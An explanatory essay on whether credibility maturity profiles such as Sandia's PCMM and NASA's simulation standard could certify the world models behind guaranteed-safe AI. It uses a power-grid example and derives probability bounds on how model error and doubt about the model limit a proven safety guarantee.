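# Could a credibility maturity profile certify the world models of guaranteed-safe AI?

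## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and what must its world model do?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. Before the system's output can affect the world, a separate program must prove that the result will be acceptable, or that the chance of an unacceptable result is below an agreed limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced the name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and grouped several older research agendas under it.

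The case for guaranteed-safe AI starts from the limits of testing. Developers mostly check a new AI model by having testers probe it for bad behaviour, then fixing what they find. This turns up failures but can't show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Even a long record without failures is evidence of safety only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But other drivers may get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, and then the figure no longer holds.

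### One order to a power grid

The proposal adds three components to the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's output would affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

Dalrymple and colleagues list power grids among the infrastructure that the approach might protect, so take a grid, with invented figures. An AI system that balances supply and demand proposes to send another 200 megawatts down a transmission line that already carries 700. The line can safely carry 1,000. The specification therefore requires the load on that line to stay at or below 1,000 megawatts for the next hour. (A real specification would have many more conditions, on voltage and frequency as well as load.)

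The world model takes the present state of the grid and the proposed order, and returns the outcomes that could follow. Suppose its builders assumed that changes in demand and wind can add at most 80 megawatts to this line within the hour. The highest load the model allows is then 700 + 200 + 80 = 980 megawatts. The verifier checks whether every case within the model satisfies the specification. Since 980 is below 1,000, the proof succeeds and the order goes out. If the AI had asked for 250 megawatts, the worst case would have been 1,030, the proof would have failed, and a simpler backup controller would have kept the grid running without the order.

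The verifier doesn't need information about how the AI arrived at its proposal. This is a large part of the attraction, because the AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands. But the verifier does need the world model. Without one, it could only check rules about the AI's outputs, such as "never move more than 250 megawatts at once". To check whether an order would overload the line, it needs a description of the grid that connects the order to its effect on the line.

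### The definition, and the term it lacks

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from one or more world models, one or more safety specifications and a verifier. They attach three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which ideally come out of collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation increases.
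3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification, "and if feasible" overapproximates them conservatively.

A model overapproximates when it allows for more than can really happen. For example, engineers who think that swings on the line never exceed 60 megawatts might write 80 into the model. The verifier will then sometimes reject an order that would have been harmless.

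The third condition is the most demanding and the most loosely worded. "All potential future effects" of an order to a grid could include a second line taking up the load when the first trips, the operators' response to the alarm, and customers' behaviour when prices move. But the authors write that a world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the system's purpose. They doubt anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, so they suggest listing things people might do and having the verifier check the specification against each one.

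Their appendix restates the definition in symbols. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

which means that for each state and action it returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. It returns a set, and not necessarily a single distribution, so that the modeller can leave open which distribution is correct. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions. The specification ψ gives each pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed-safe system is then the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, where V(π, m) falls in some permissible range.

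Nothing in the tuple represents how the real grid behaves. The specification and the verifier both take a policy and a model as inputs, so the formal definition could still be satisfied if a false model replaced a true one.

In the grid example, suppose a storm can in fact add 150 megawatts to the line. The load reaches 700 + 200 + 150 = 1,050 megawatts and the line overheats. The proof correctly established that the load peaks at 980 megawatts, below the limit of 1,000, if swings stay within 80 megawatts, but the storm's swing was larger. A more rigorous verifier would have made no difference, because any verifier takes the 80 as given. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, similarly warn mathematicians using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, that a certificate shows that a conclusion follows from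 its assumptions, but the reader still has to find out what the statement means.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right as a comparison with other methods. An engineer can look up the figure of 80 megawatts and dispute it, which is hardly possible when the same assumption lies somewhere in a neural network's training data. But the guarantee also requires a reason to believe the assumption, and writing it down doesn't provide one.

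### A ladder of world models

There are many ways to get a world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues arrange them on a scale from 0 to 5:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the AI's training data and design.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator, which predicts what will happen without showing how.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system that generates probabilistic causal models (explicit accounts of what causes what, and how likely). People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
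- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models that come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics, which roughly means that the simplification leaves out nothing the underlying laws allow.
- Level 5: no world model again, but for the opposite reason. The specification has to hold in every possible world.

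Level 5 is unbeatable for some purposes. For example, a cap on the size of any single order to the grid holds whatever the grid is like. A guarantee that the line will not overload can't reach this level, because there are possible worlds in which it does. Most of what people want from a safe grid controller also depends on what the grid is like.

The scale ranks approaches by how much safety they would give "if successfully implemented". It doesn't cover whether anyone has succeeded or how to tell. A Level 4 model of a national grid would outrank a Level 1 simulator that had matched ten years of grid records, even if nobody had ever compared the Level 4 model with a measurement. The level descriptions mention expert audits, agreement with human-made models and derivation from physics, but not comparison with observations of the system itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does say that people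 must be able to trust the model's correctness, and infers that the model should ideally be interpretable, but an expert can understand a model that is wrong.

The level a world model can reach depends on what it models. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the operating environment. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-written models would be adequate for human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For those, they suggest that language models write the world model as a program, which could reach anywhere from Level 2 to Level 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Another option is to learn a distribution of candidate theories from data. Deriving models from physics would require immense computation, and the specification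 would also have to keep the system within conditions where the physics is known to be accurate. More recently, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposed models that agents learn from experience while building a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. This is still a research programme, though the paper cites earlier work on learned models whose abstraction error can be measured.

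A single system can mix levels, with strong models of its own hardware and weaker ones of society. A grid system would have to mix them. The proof used the heating of a loaded cable, which is textbook physics, and the 80 megawatts, which depends on the weather and on what millions of people switch on.

### From writing proofs to checking assumptions

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, proof was itself a serious obstacle, because strong guarantees of even simple software properties required highly specialised labour. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system core that took about twenty person-years to verify.

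AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

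A small program checks those millions of lines, so people only have to read what the proof assumes and what it claims to show. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme that now concentrates on verification tools. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". For Fermat's theorem that base is small. The statement fits on one line, and Anthropic compared Claude's version with the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The base is larger for software, and people have already found mistakes in it.

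*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines the method behind the library proofs, which typically run to about 600,000 lines each. Each proof starts from a fuzz harness, a short test program that feeds random bytes into a library, and shows that this program never crashes on any input under 64 megabytes. But a harness usually calls the library in one fixed way. *Pre-QED* gives the example of a library that reads data from a stream, whose harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The proof that this never crashes is correct. However, a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, which the library's rules permit, runs 16 bytes past the end of the data. The proof missed this error because it covered only one pattern of use. In effect, the harness was a model of the library's users that left out things real users do. *Pre-QED* concludes that the bottleneck is now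 deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it.

The description of the machine can be wrong too. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines, with a proof of about 1.6 million lines. The proof rests on a formal model of the RISC-V processor design, which the body responsible for RISC-V has adopted. They found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the processor model, which they corrected. This is about as favourable a case as a world model will get, because people designed the processor and wrote down how it should behave, whereas no such document exists for a power grid's customers.

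Specifications have the same weakness. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One encryption component still had a defect because its specification didn't match the published standard, and the proof checked the code only against the specification. Standard test cases, trials with other people's software, and human review caught the errors that the proofs missed.

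### Two meanings of "verification"

Some builders of formal models now test them before proving anything about them. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy the functions of the standard Python interpreter into Lean. They compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before the agents tried to prove theorems about it. A guarantee about Python itself needs both the tests, which gave evidence that the copy behaves like Python, and the proofs, which established facts about the copy.

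Engineers who simulate bridges, reactors or weather have long had names for this kind of work, one of which has a different meaning in AI safety. In simulation, verification means checking that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. For example, the developers of a grid simulator that advances in small time steps shorten the steps and see whether the answer stops changing, or they run a simplified case that they can also solve by hand. Validation means measuring the model's accuracy by comparing its results with observations of the real system, such as the recorded loads on neighbouring lines after a power station failed. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far off the answer could be, given what the modellers don't know about the inputs, the equations and the numerical method. It might yield a range of 910 to 990 megawatts with a stated probability, instead of a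 single load of 940 megawatts.

In guaranteed-safe AI, verification means proving that the AI system meets its specification relative to the world model. So a grid controller could pass verification in both senses and still cause a blackout. The simulator might solve its equations perfectly, and the verifier might prove that the controller's order is safe according to those equations, but the equations might leave out something the grid does in a storm. Of these activities, only validation directly compares the model's results with the real grid.

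Validation can't always cover the conditions in which people will rely on a model. The range of conditions in which they have compared the model with observations is its validation domain, and the range in which they will rely on it is its application domain. For Python, the two can overlap a good deal, because tests take little effort and a crash does no harm. Grid operators can't cause tens of thousands of blackouts to see whether the model predicts them. Even where observations are plentiful, accuracy isn't enough. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in what a system observes, remembers or executes can also lead it to unsafe decisions.

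Engineers have long had to rely on simulations of things they could not fully test, and they have developed ways to record how far a simulation can be trusted. They call this trust credibility, meaning confidence in a model's predictions for a stated use, based on collected evidence. One way to record it is a maturity profile, which gives each element of a modelling effort a score for how rigorously it was assessed. A well-known example is the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, which scores six elements from 0 to 3. If the world model behind a guaranteed-safe AI received the highest score on all six, would that justify relying on the guarantee, or would it show only that the modellers had been diligent?

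## What does a credibility maturity profile measure?

A credibility maturity profile measures how thoroughly people have built, checked and tested a simulation for a particular use, not how closely its predictions match what happens. The designers of these profiles expect careful work and accurate predictions to usually go together, but they warn against treating a score for one as a score for the other.

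*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) presents the PCMM, which was designed for engineers who simulate complex systems by solving differential equations on large computers. Sandia has used it mainly for nuclear weapons. The three engineers thought that when a large analysis has serious consequences, someone has to examine every part of the work. They had heard colleagues argue that the simulation with the most detailed physics must predict best, or that a result was trustworthy because a particular scientist had produced it, and they thought neither argument was enough to justify relying on such an analysis.

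### Six elements, four levels

A profile lists the scores for the PCMM's six elements in this order:

1. Representation and geometric fidelity: how much of the real system's detail the model includes.
2. Physics and material model fidelity: how far the model rests on physical laws, as opposed to fits to past data.
3. Code verification: how well the team has tested that the software solves its equations correctly.
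4. Solution verification: how well the team knows the numerical error in these particular calculations, and whether anyone has checked the inputs and outputs for human mistakes.
5. Model validation: how carefully the team has compared the results with experiments.
6. Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis: how thoroughly the team has estimated the spread of possible results and found which inputs matter most.

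At level 0 the team relies on its own judgement. At level 1 it has made some informal assessment, and at level 2 some formal assessment with some peer review. Level 3 requires formal assessment of essentially everything that matters and independent peer review. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it. Assessors can give fractional scores, such as 1.5 for a team that has met half the requirements of level 2.

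The lowest and highest levels differ as follows:

| Element | Level 0 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Little or no detail of the system | Every component as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Unknown form, or entirely fitted to data | Physics-based throughout, with little calibration and a sound physical basis for extrapolation |
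| Code verification | Minimal software testing | Rigorous benchmark tests of all important algorithms and features |
| Solution verification | Unknown or large numerical errors | Small numerical errors on all important outputs, and independent reruns of important simulations |
| Model validation | Few, if any, comparisons with measurements | Measured accuracy for all important outputs, in conditions directly relevant to the application |
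| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Single runs with fixed inputs | Comprehensive treatment of both random variation and lack of knowledge, with no significant assumptions |

For validation, level 3 calls for two types of experiment. A separate effects test isolates one physical process, while an integral effects test involves several at once, in conditions close to the application's. For a power grid, engineers might heat a length of cable in a laboratory and also record the temperature of a working line through a storm. At level 3, most predictions of the integral tests should be "blind", meaning made before the modellers see the results.

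A comparison with experiments is only informative if the computer has solved the equations correctly. Suppose that a grid simulator's equations overstate the load on a line by 60 megawatts, and that a programming error happens to subtract 60. The results will match the records, and the team will wrongly conclude that its equations are right. Oberkampf and colleagues therefore limit the scores for validation and for uncertainty quantification:

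score ≤ min(code verification, solution verification) + 2.

For example, if code verification scores 1 and solution verification scores 0, validation can't score more than 2, even if an assessor looking at validation alone would have given it a 3.

This rule is fairly weak. The scale stops at 3, so the limit has no effect once both verification scores reach 1. At level 1, a team needs only a rough estimate of the numerical errors in some of its outputs, so a profile could in principle combine level 1 verification with a 3 for validation.

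### What changes when a score rises

The 2007 report works through a hypothetical profile of [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0]. These scores describe a model with a simplified layout but physics-based descriptions of all the important processes. The model's team has compared the software with a few benchmark solutions, but hasn't formally assessed the numerical errors. The team has also made limited comparisons with experiments, perhaps in conditions unlike those of the application, and hasn't quantified the uncertainty.

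The team then runs the simulation many times with different strengths for the welded joints in a component, and finds that weld strength has a large effect on the result. The profile's last score rises from 0 to 1, giving [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1]. The decision maker now knows roughly how much the system's performance depends on the welds, but the accuracy of the predictions has not changed.

The grid team would raise its score in the same way by replacing its single prediction of 940 megawatts with a range of 910 to 990. The operators could then see how close the load might come to the limit. But if a storm drives the real load to 1,050, the original prediction is still 110 megawatts too low, despite the higher score.

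Even for validation, Oberkampf and colleagues score how precisely and completely the team has measured the model's accuracy, not how closely the model matches experiments. A simulator that was wrong by 200 megawatts in every storm could earn a 3 for validation if the team had established this with excellent experiments. Conversely, a model that consists entirely of fits to past data scores 0 for physics fidelity, however well it predicts.

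Solution verification is a partial exception, since the higher levels require small numerical errors. But these errors come from solving the model's equations, not from the equations themselves.

The scores also don't show whether the model is good enough for its purpose. Oberkampf and colleagues want assessors to score the work first, with little or no regard for the project's needs, because they think this keeps the assessment objective. The project then sets the level it requires for each element. In their example, the required levels are [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3]. The original profile of [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0] meets the requirement only for physics fidelity and code verification. It falls short by one level for representation and validation, by two for solution verification, and by three for uncertainty quantification. A team that closed all these gaps would have done as much checking as the project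 required, but the checks might still show that the model is poor.

The scores don't cover whether the team can produce its evidence. Oberkampf and colleagues leave documentation, traceability and reproducibility out of the scale because, they argue, these prove that the evidence exists but don't affect its quality. They consider all three important for certifying the safety of systems that could harm the public, but a regulator would have to ask for them separately.

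### Why averaging misleads

Although people who receive six scores often want a single one, Oberkampf and colleagues strongly recommend against combining them. They compare averaging the scores to calculating a chain's breaking strength from the average strength of its links. The levels within an element are ordered, but the elements share no common unit for trading a point of code verification for a point of validation.

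For example, a profile of [3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 3] averages 2.5, and a profile of [2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2] averages 2. The first model has the higher average, even though its team has made few, if any, comparisons with measurements.

The three engineers accept that pressure from managers to summarise the scores can be irresistible. In that case, they recommend always giving the minimum, average and maximum together. For [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0] these are 0, 0.8 and 2. For another of their examples, a system with four subsystems and so 24 scores, they are 0, 1.1 and 2. From the minimum, the decision maker at least knows to look for the weakest part.

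A verifier in guaranteed-safe AI might prove that the chance of overloading a power line is below one in a million. That figure can't be combined with a validation score of 2, because the score isn't the probability that the model is right and can't be converted into extra megawatts of safety margin.

### The case for reading more into a high score

Some passages in the 2007 report support a stronger reading. Oberkampf and colleagues describe level 3 as commonly appropriate for high-consequence systems where certification rests mainly on simulation rather than complete tests of the system. A world model used to approve actions nobody has tried is in a similar position. They also write that accuracy would commonly increase as the scores improve, although the two do not correspond one-to-one.

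Accuracy would tend to improve as scores rise, because a team that tests its code will find bugs and fix them, and a team that compares its results with experiments will notice when the equations are wrong. A model with low scores may still be accurate, but more errors could go unnoticed.

A profile can also contain information that a record of past accuracy lacks. Oberkampf and colleagues compare two models that agree equally well with the data, one calibrated on separate effects tests alone and one that had to be calibrated on integral tests. They judge that the first has more predictive capability. In the grid example, one model might use laboratory measurements of a cable and match the storm records without further adjustment, while another might match them only because engineers adjusted it to fit. Most people would rather rely on the first model in a new kind of storm, even though both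 have the same past accuracy.

These are good reasons to prefer a model with high scores, but they aren't enough to certify one. The phrase "commonly appropriate" describes how much checking such a decision calls for, and a model can receive all that checking and still do badly. The same report describes the PCMM as only one of many factors in a decision about risk. Kelly, Rider and colleagues take a similar view in *I Don’t Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*. They wanted supercomputer designers to apply the PCMM to their own simulators, and thought most of those simulators made predictions that could not be defended. But they saw the PCMM as a way to organise evidence for decision makers, who would still need expert judgement.

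Sandia later removed some of the wording that had encouraged the stronger reading. In the original table, the heading above the level 3 column mentioned qualification and certification. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, deleted the column headings and changed "maturity level" to "level", because users had mistaken the scores for grades. They also rejected an unwritten rule that simulations for the weapons programme should reach level 2, since results with lower scores were often useful. They opposed all summary indexes because they thought these implied a deceptive precision.

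Their revision had nine elements. It split validation into more detailed parts and added elements for the quality of the experimental data and for how well the team understood its customer's needs. It also set conditions a team must meet before an assessment begins, including some comparison of the simulation's results with physical data.

### NASA's scale includes agreement with data

NASA developed its own standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and its designers also chose to score the work behind a simulation. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, an early proposal by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, explains that when a critical decision depends on a simulation, nobody has data on the real system in its real environment, or they wouldn't need the simulation. So nobody can score the accuracy of the prediction at the time of the decision.

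They recommend giving the decision maker a best estimate with its uncertainty, and a separate rating of the rigour behind it. A result such as "4.0 ± 0.1 with 95% confidence" could come from years of careful work or from a guess, so it is neither credible nor incredible by itself. They stress that the rating doesn't measure credibility, which each decision maker has to judge.

NASA eventually adopted a rather different scale. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has eleven factors with levels from 0 to 4. Five of them concern the model's development:

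- the origin and quality of the data behind the model
- verification
- validation
- technical review
- management of the development process

The other six concern a particular use of the model:

- how well the proposed use fits the model's limits and its previous uses
- the origin and quality of the inputs
- the treatment of uncertainty
- how well the analysts know which inputs the results are sensitive to
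- technical review
- management of the process

Unlike the PCMM, the standard gives no partial credit. It agrees with the PCMM on aggregation, and advises against combining the factors.

The biggest difference is in validation, where NASA requires the model to compare favourably with data. Level 1 requires only a sound concept of the problem and the model. For level 2, at least some important outputs must agree with measurements from a similar system. For level 3, all important outputs must agree with measurements of the real system in a representative environment, over a significant part of its operating range. Level 4 requires every output to agree with measurements of the real system in its actual environment, over the whole range. (At levels 2 to 4, a more detailed model that itself meets the conditions can stand in for the measurements.)

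The simulator that was always wrong by 200 megawatts could therefore score 3 for validation on the PCMM, but no more than 1 on NASA's scale if the project counted that error as unfavourable. A high NASA score for validation is evidence of accuracy in the conditions the engineers tested.

The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as favourable. NASA requires projects to define this, but at a minimum the uncertainty ranges of the prediction and the measurement must overlap. For example, a simulator's prediction of 700 to 1,000 megawatts would meet this minimum if the measured load were between 980 and 1,020. A model that predicts a wide range meets it more easily than a precise one, so a project would need a stricter criterion for the score to be informative.

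Agreement can also come from faulty measurements. NASA's handbook for the standard (2026) warns that errors in the reference data can make an invalid model look excellent. For example, a temperature sensor may give false readings because it touches something hot. NASA calls such false agreement potentially the most dangerous kind of validation error, because it removes the incentive to look for mistakes.

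Models often can't reach the top level. Many scientific missions consist of one spacecraft, so engineers can't compare a model with the real system in its real environment before the spacecraft flies. NASA therefore says that validation can't score above 3 before the first mission. The same limit would apply to a model of a grid in a storm more severe than any on record.

### Applying the standard to AI models

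In the February 2026 handbook, NASA writes that the standard should apply in most cases where an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, or contributes significantly to such a prediction. A neural network that predicted the load on a transmission line would fall under the standard. Chatbots, image generators and note-taking software mostly fall outside it, and NASA recommends other criteria for them.

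NASA suggests assessing an AI model's credibility much like that of other statistical models. Assessors should find out where the training data came from, what assumptions lie behind them, and how the developers designed and trained the model. They should then evaluate the model on validation data independent of the training data.

The handbook gives most weight to the data. The developers should show, where relevant, that they had enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence the application needs, and that the data include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. They should also look for coincidental patterns the model may have learned, and consider whether the training data were so clean that the model can't cope with the noise in real measurements. The size of the network also matters, because a network that is too simple can't match the real system's behaviour and one that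 is too complex may learn coincidences.

In practice, an assessor may be unable to check much of this. Developers often keep training data private, even when they release a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). NASA says that this may make evaluation difficult or impossible. It particularly affects the data factor, because even level 1 requires the assessor to know the sources of all the significant data.

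Engineers also train neural networks to imitate slower simulators. The handbook notes that such a network inherits all of the simulator's assumptions and limitations and adds some of its own. If a grid simulator leaves out how storms affect electricity demand, a network that imitates it perfectly will too.

### Do assessors agree, and do high scores go with good predictions?

If a profile is to support a certificate, different assessors should give the same simulation similar scores. But Hills and colleagues found that teams at Sandia differed significantly in how they approached PCMM assessments and interpreted the descriptions. Sometimes one analyst filled in the table quickly, while other times a whole team met several times to agree on the scores. Even specialists found some descriptions vague enough to have several meanings. The 2007 report's summary calls for external peer reviewers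 at level 2, but its main text calls for internal ones.

Hills and colleagues rewrote the descriptions, trained a group of specialists in six sessions, and had four teams try an intermediate version. The teams saw value in the process, especially because it made people talk to each other and to their customers. But they found it hard to reach consensus and had to make many compromises, and some of the feedback was that the tool was too complicated and too subjective. The tool now plots the lowest, middle and highest scores when a team can't agree. Each team assessed a different simulation, so the trial couldn't show whether two teams would give the same simulation similar scores.

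There is also little evidence here on whether high scores go with good predictions. Blattnig and colleagues accept that results with low ratings will sometimes turn out closer to experiment than results with high ratings. They expect such cases to be exceptions if the scale is well chosen, but they assume this and don't test it. Six years after the first version of the PCMM, Hills and colleagues at Sandia listed among the questions "yet to be answered" whether any generation of it helps analysts do better analysis.

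Blind prediction exercises would offer a fairly direct test. In the Sandia Fracture Challenges, for example, teams of modellers predict how a metal specimen will crack before they see the laboratory results. Independent assessors could score each team's profile before the results came out, then check whether teams with higher scores made smaller errors. Ideally, two groups of assessors would score every profile, which would also show how far the groups agreed.

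If the higher-scoring teams did better, decision makers would have a good reason to prefer models with high scores. But the result would describe how teams did on average under the conditions of the exercise. A grid operator who relies on a guarantee needs to know how wrong a particular model could be about the next order.

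## How does doubt about the world model limit the guarantee?

People can use a proof about a world model to estimate how likely harm is in the real world only if they have quantified their doubt about the model. If grid operators are 95% confident in their model, even a perfect proof lets them claim at most a 95% chance of safety, unless they have other evidence. Even in a model they trust, small errors accumulate with every command the controller sends.

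### Errors that accumulate

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. In a footnote they give a very simple example. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. If a policy provably satisfies the specification relative to the model, then it satisfies it in reality with probability at least

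(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. The same bound holds at each later step if the model was right at all the earlier ones. So the model is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and when it is, the proof covers what really happened.

If a grid controller sends one order a minute and its model is wrong at most once in a million steps, the bound over a day is about 99.9%. After a million steps, or just under two years, the bound falls to about 37%. To keep it at 99.9% for that long, ε would have to be near one in a billion.

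Splitting the proof into shorter ones doesn't reduce the total risk. The specification for the power line covers one hour, or 60 steps, and the chance of a model error in that hour is at most 6 in 100,000. But people depend on the grid hour after hour, and the risk adds up.

The real grid would probably do better than 37%, because the formula treats every model error as a disaster. A swing of 90 megawatts exceeds the model's assumed maximum of 80, but does no harm if the line is half empty. But to claim more than 37%, operators need a further argument about which errors are harmless.

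The condition "if it was right there" also matters. Without it, the probability of no errors in n steps is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − nε when each step has an error probability of at most ε and the errors could be related in any way. For a million steps and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is zero.

### The general form

Many world models give probabilities for what happens next, so "wrong" needs a more careful definition. Let ε be the largest amount by which the model's probability for any event at the next step can differ from the true probability. Now imagine the model and the real grid running side by side from the same state. It is possible to pair their random outcomes so that they match at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, and then they match for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the verifier has proved that the policy violates the specification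 with probability at most p in the model, then in reality

P(violation) ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ p + nε.

For example, suppose p is one in a million, ε is one in ten million, and the controller runs for 10,000 steps. The model's errors then contribute up to one in a thousand, which is a thousand times as much as the risk in the proof. (If the model returns a set of distributions, the true distribution has to lie within ε of at least one of them.)

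Reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns from rewards, has a related result called the simulation lemma, which bounds how badly a model can misjudge the total reward a policy will earn. In *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this bound grows with the square of the time horizon, because an error at one step can change the rewards at all later steps. The chance of a violation grows no faster than the horizon, because each run counts as at most one violation.

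Better mathematics can tighten such bounds, but only slightly when the model's error is small enough for a useful guarantee. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives the tightest possible bound on the misjudgement, which grows less than proportionally with the model's error. The formula above behaves similarly. At a million steps and an ε of one in a million, nε is 100%, while 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ is 63%. At a much smaller ε, the two are almost equal.

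### Why average accuracy isn't enough

In these formulas, ε has to hold for every state the system can reach and every action it can take there. An average is much easier to measure but can be very misleading.

Suppose a grid model is perfect except in one rare condition, which occurs in one of every 10,000 recorded minutes. In that condition, the model is wrong one minute in 100, so its average error rate over the whole record is one in a million. But if a new controller keeps the grid in that condition for an hour, the chance that the model is right throughout is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

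The same survey gives a second version of the simulation lemma that does use an average error, measured under the policy that collected the data. It then adds a term for how far the new policy differs from that one. So a model tested on orders given by human operators gives a good bound for a controller that behaves like them but a poor one for a controller that finds new ways to run the grid.

Because ε only has to hold in reachable conditions, the designers can limit it to a certain range of conditions if the verifier can prove that the controller never takes the grid outside that range. The proof can use the model without being circular, because as long as the grid is still within the range, the error at the next step is at most ε and the side-by-side argument still applies.

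### Doubt about the whole model

So far the calculation has taken for granted that someone knows ε. But a model can be wrong from the beginning, for example because its builders never thought about storms, and then a claimed ε of one in a billion is simply false. Call the model sound if the claim about ε is true, and let x be the probability that it is unsound. From here on, let p be the bound on the risk if the model is sound, with the accumulated errors included. If the model is unsound, the cautious assumption is that a violation is certain. Altogether,

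P(violation) ≤ x + p(1 − x).

With 95% confidence in the model, x is 0.05. The bound is then 5.1% if p is one in a thousand, and 5.0% if p is one in a billion. No proof can bring the bound below 5%, because it is 5% even when p is zero.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derived the same expression for safety-critical software. They wanted to examine reasoning they had met among safety engineers: "I'm 99% confident that the chance of failure is below one in 100,000, so I can treat one in 1,000 as certain." The formula gives 0.01 + 0.00001 × 0.99, or about one in 100, which is ten times the engineer's seemingly cautious figure. To treat one in 1,000 as certain, the engineer would need 99.91% confidence that the chance of failure is below one in 10,000.

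Britain's licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s involved similar reasoning. The software in the reactor's main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it had to act. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators accepted the new figure based on the production process and extensive analysis of the code, and later testing supported it. But nobody had stated how confident the regulators were, or needed to be.

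Keeping x separate from ε matters because x counts only once, however many orders are given. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a model is perfect and a 5% chance that it fails on every order. The grid then has a 95% chance of surviving a thousand orders. The chance of failure on the next order is 5%, but multiplying 0.95 by itself a thousand times would wrongly put the chance of survival near zero. Bishop and colleagues warn against this shortcut for the same reason.

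It is pessimistic to assume that an unsound model always leads to disaster. If the operators can show that a violation has probability at most q even when the model is unsound, the bound becomes xq + p(1 − x). With x at 5% and q at one in 1,000, the first term falls to one in 20,000. The evidence for q can't come from the model. A backup can provide it, as the hardware did at Sizewell, but only if the backup doesn't depend on the model. The grid's backup controller takes over only when a proof fails, so it would have stayed idle in the storm, when the proof succeeded. It would need to respond to the measured load on the line instead.

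Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using a probability distribution over several world models. This helps with any mistake that at least one of the models avoids. All of them may still share a mistake, and x is then the chance that they do.

### Can a level of rigour stand in for a probability?

A validation score on the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) can't supply ε, although the experiments behind the score might, for the conditions they covered. The score has a better chance of supplying x, since careful work is a reason for confidence.

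Safety engineers already connect levels of rigour with probabilities. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, each associated with a range of failure probabilities. The higher levels require more demanding evidence. AI developers have adopted similar schemes. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which match precautions to a system's capabilities, as a type of safety integrity level.

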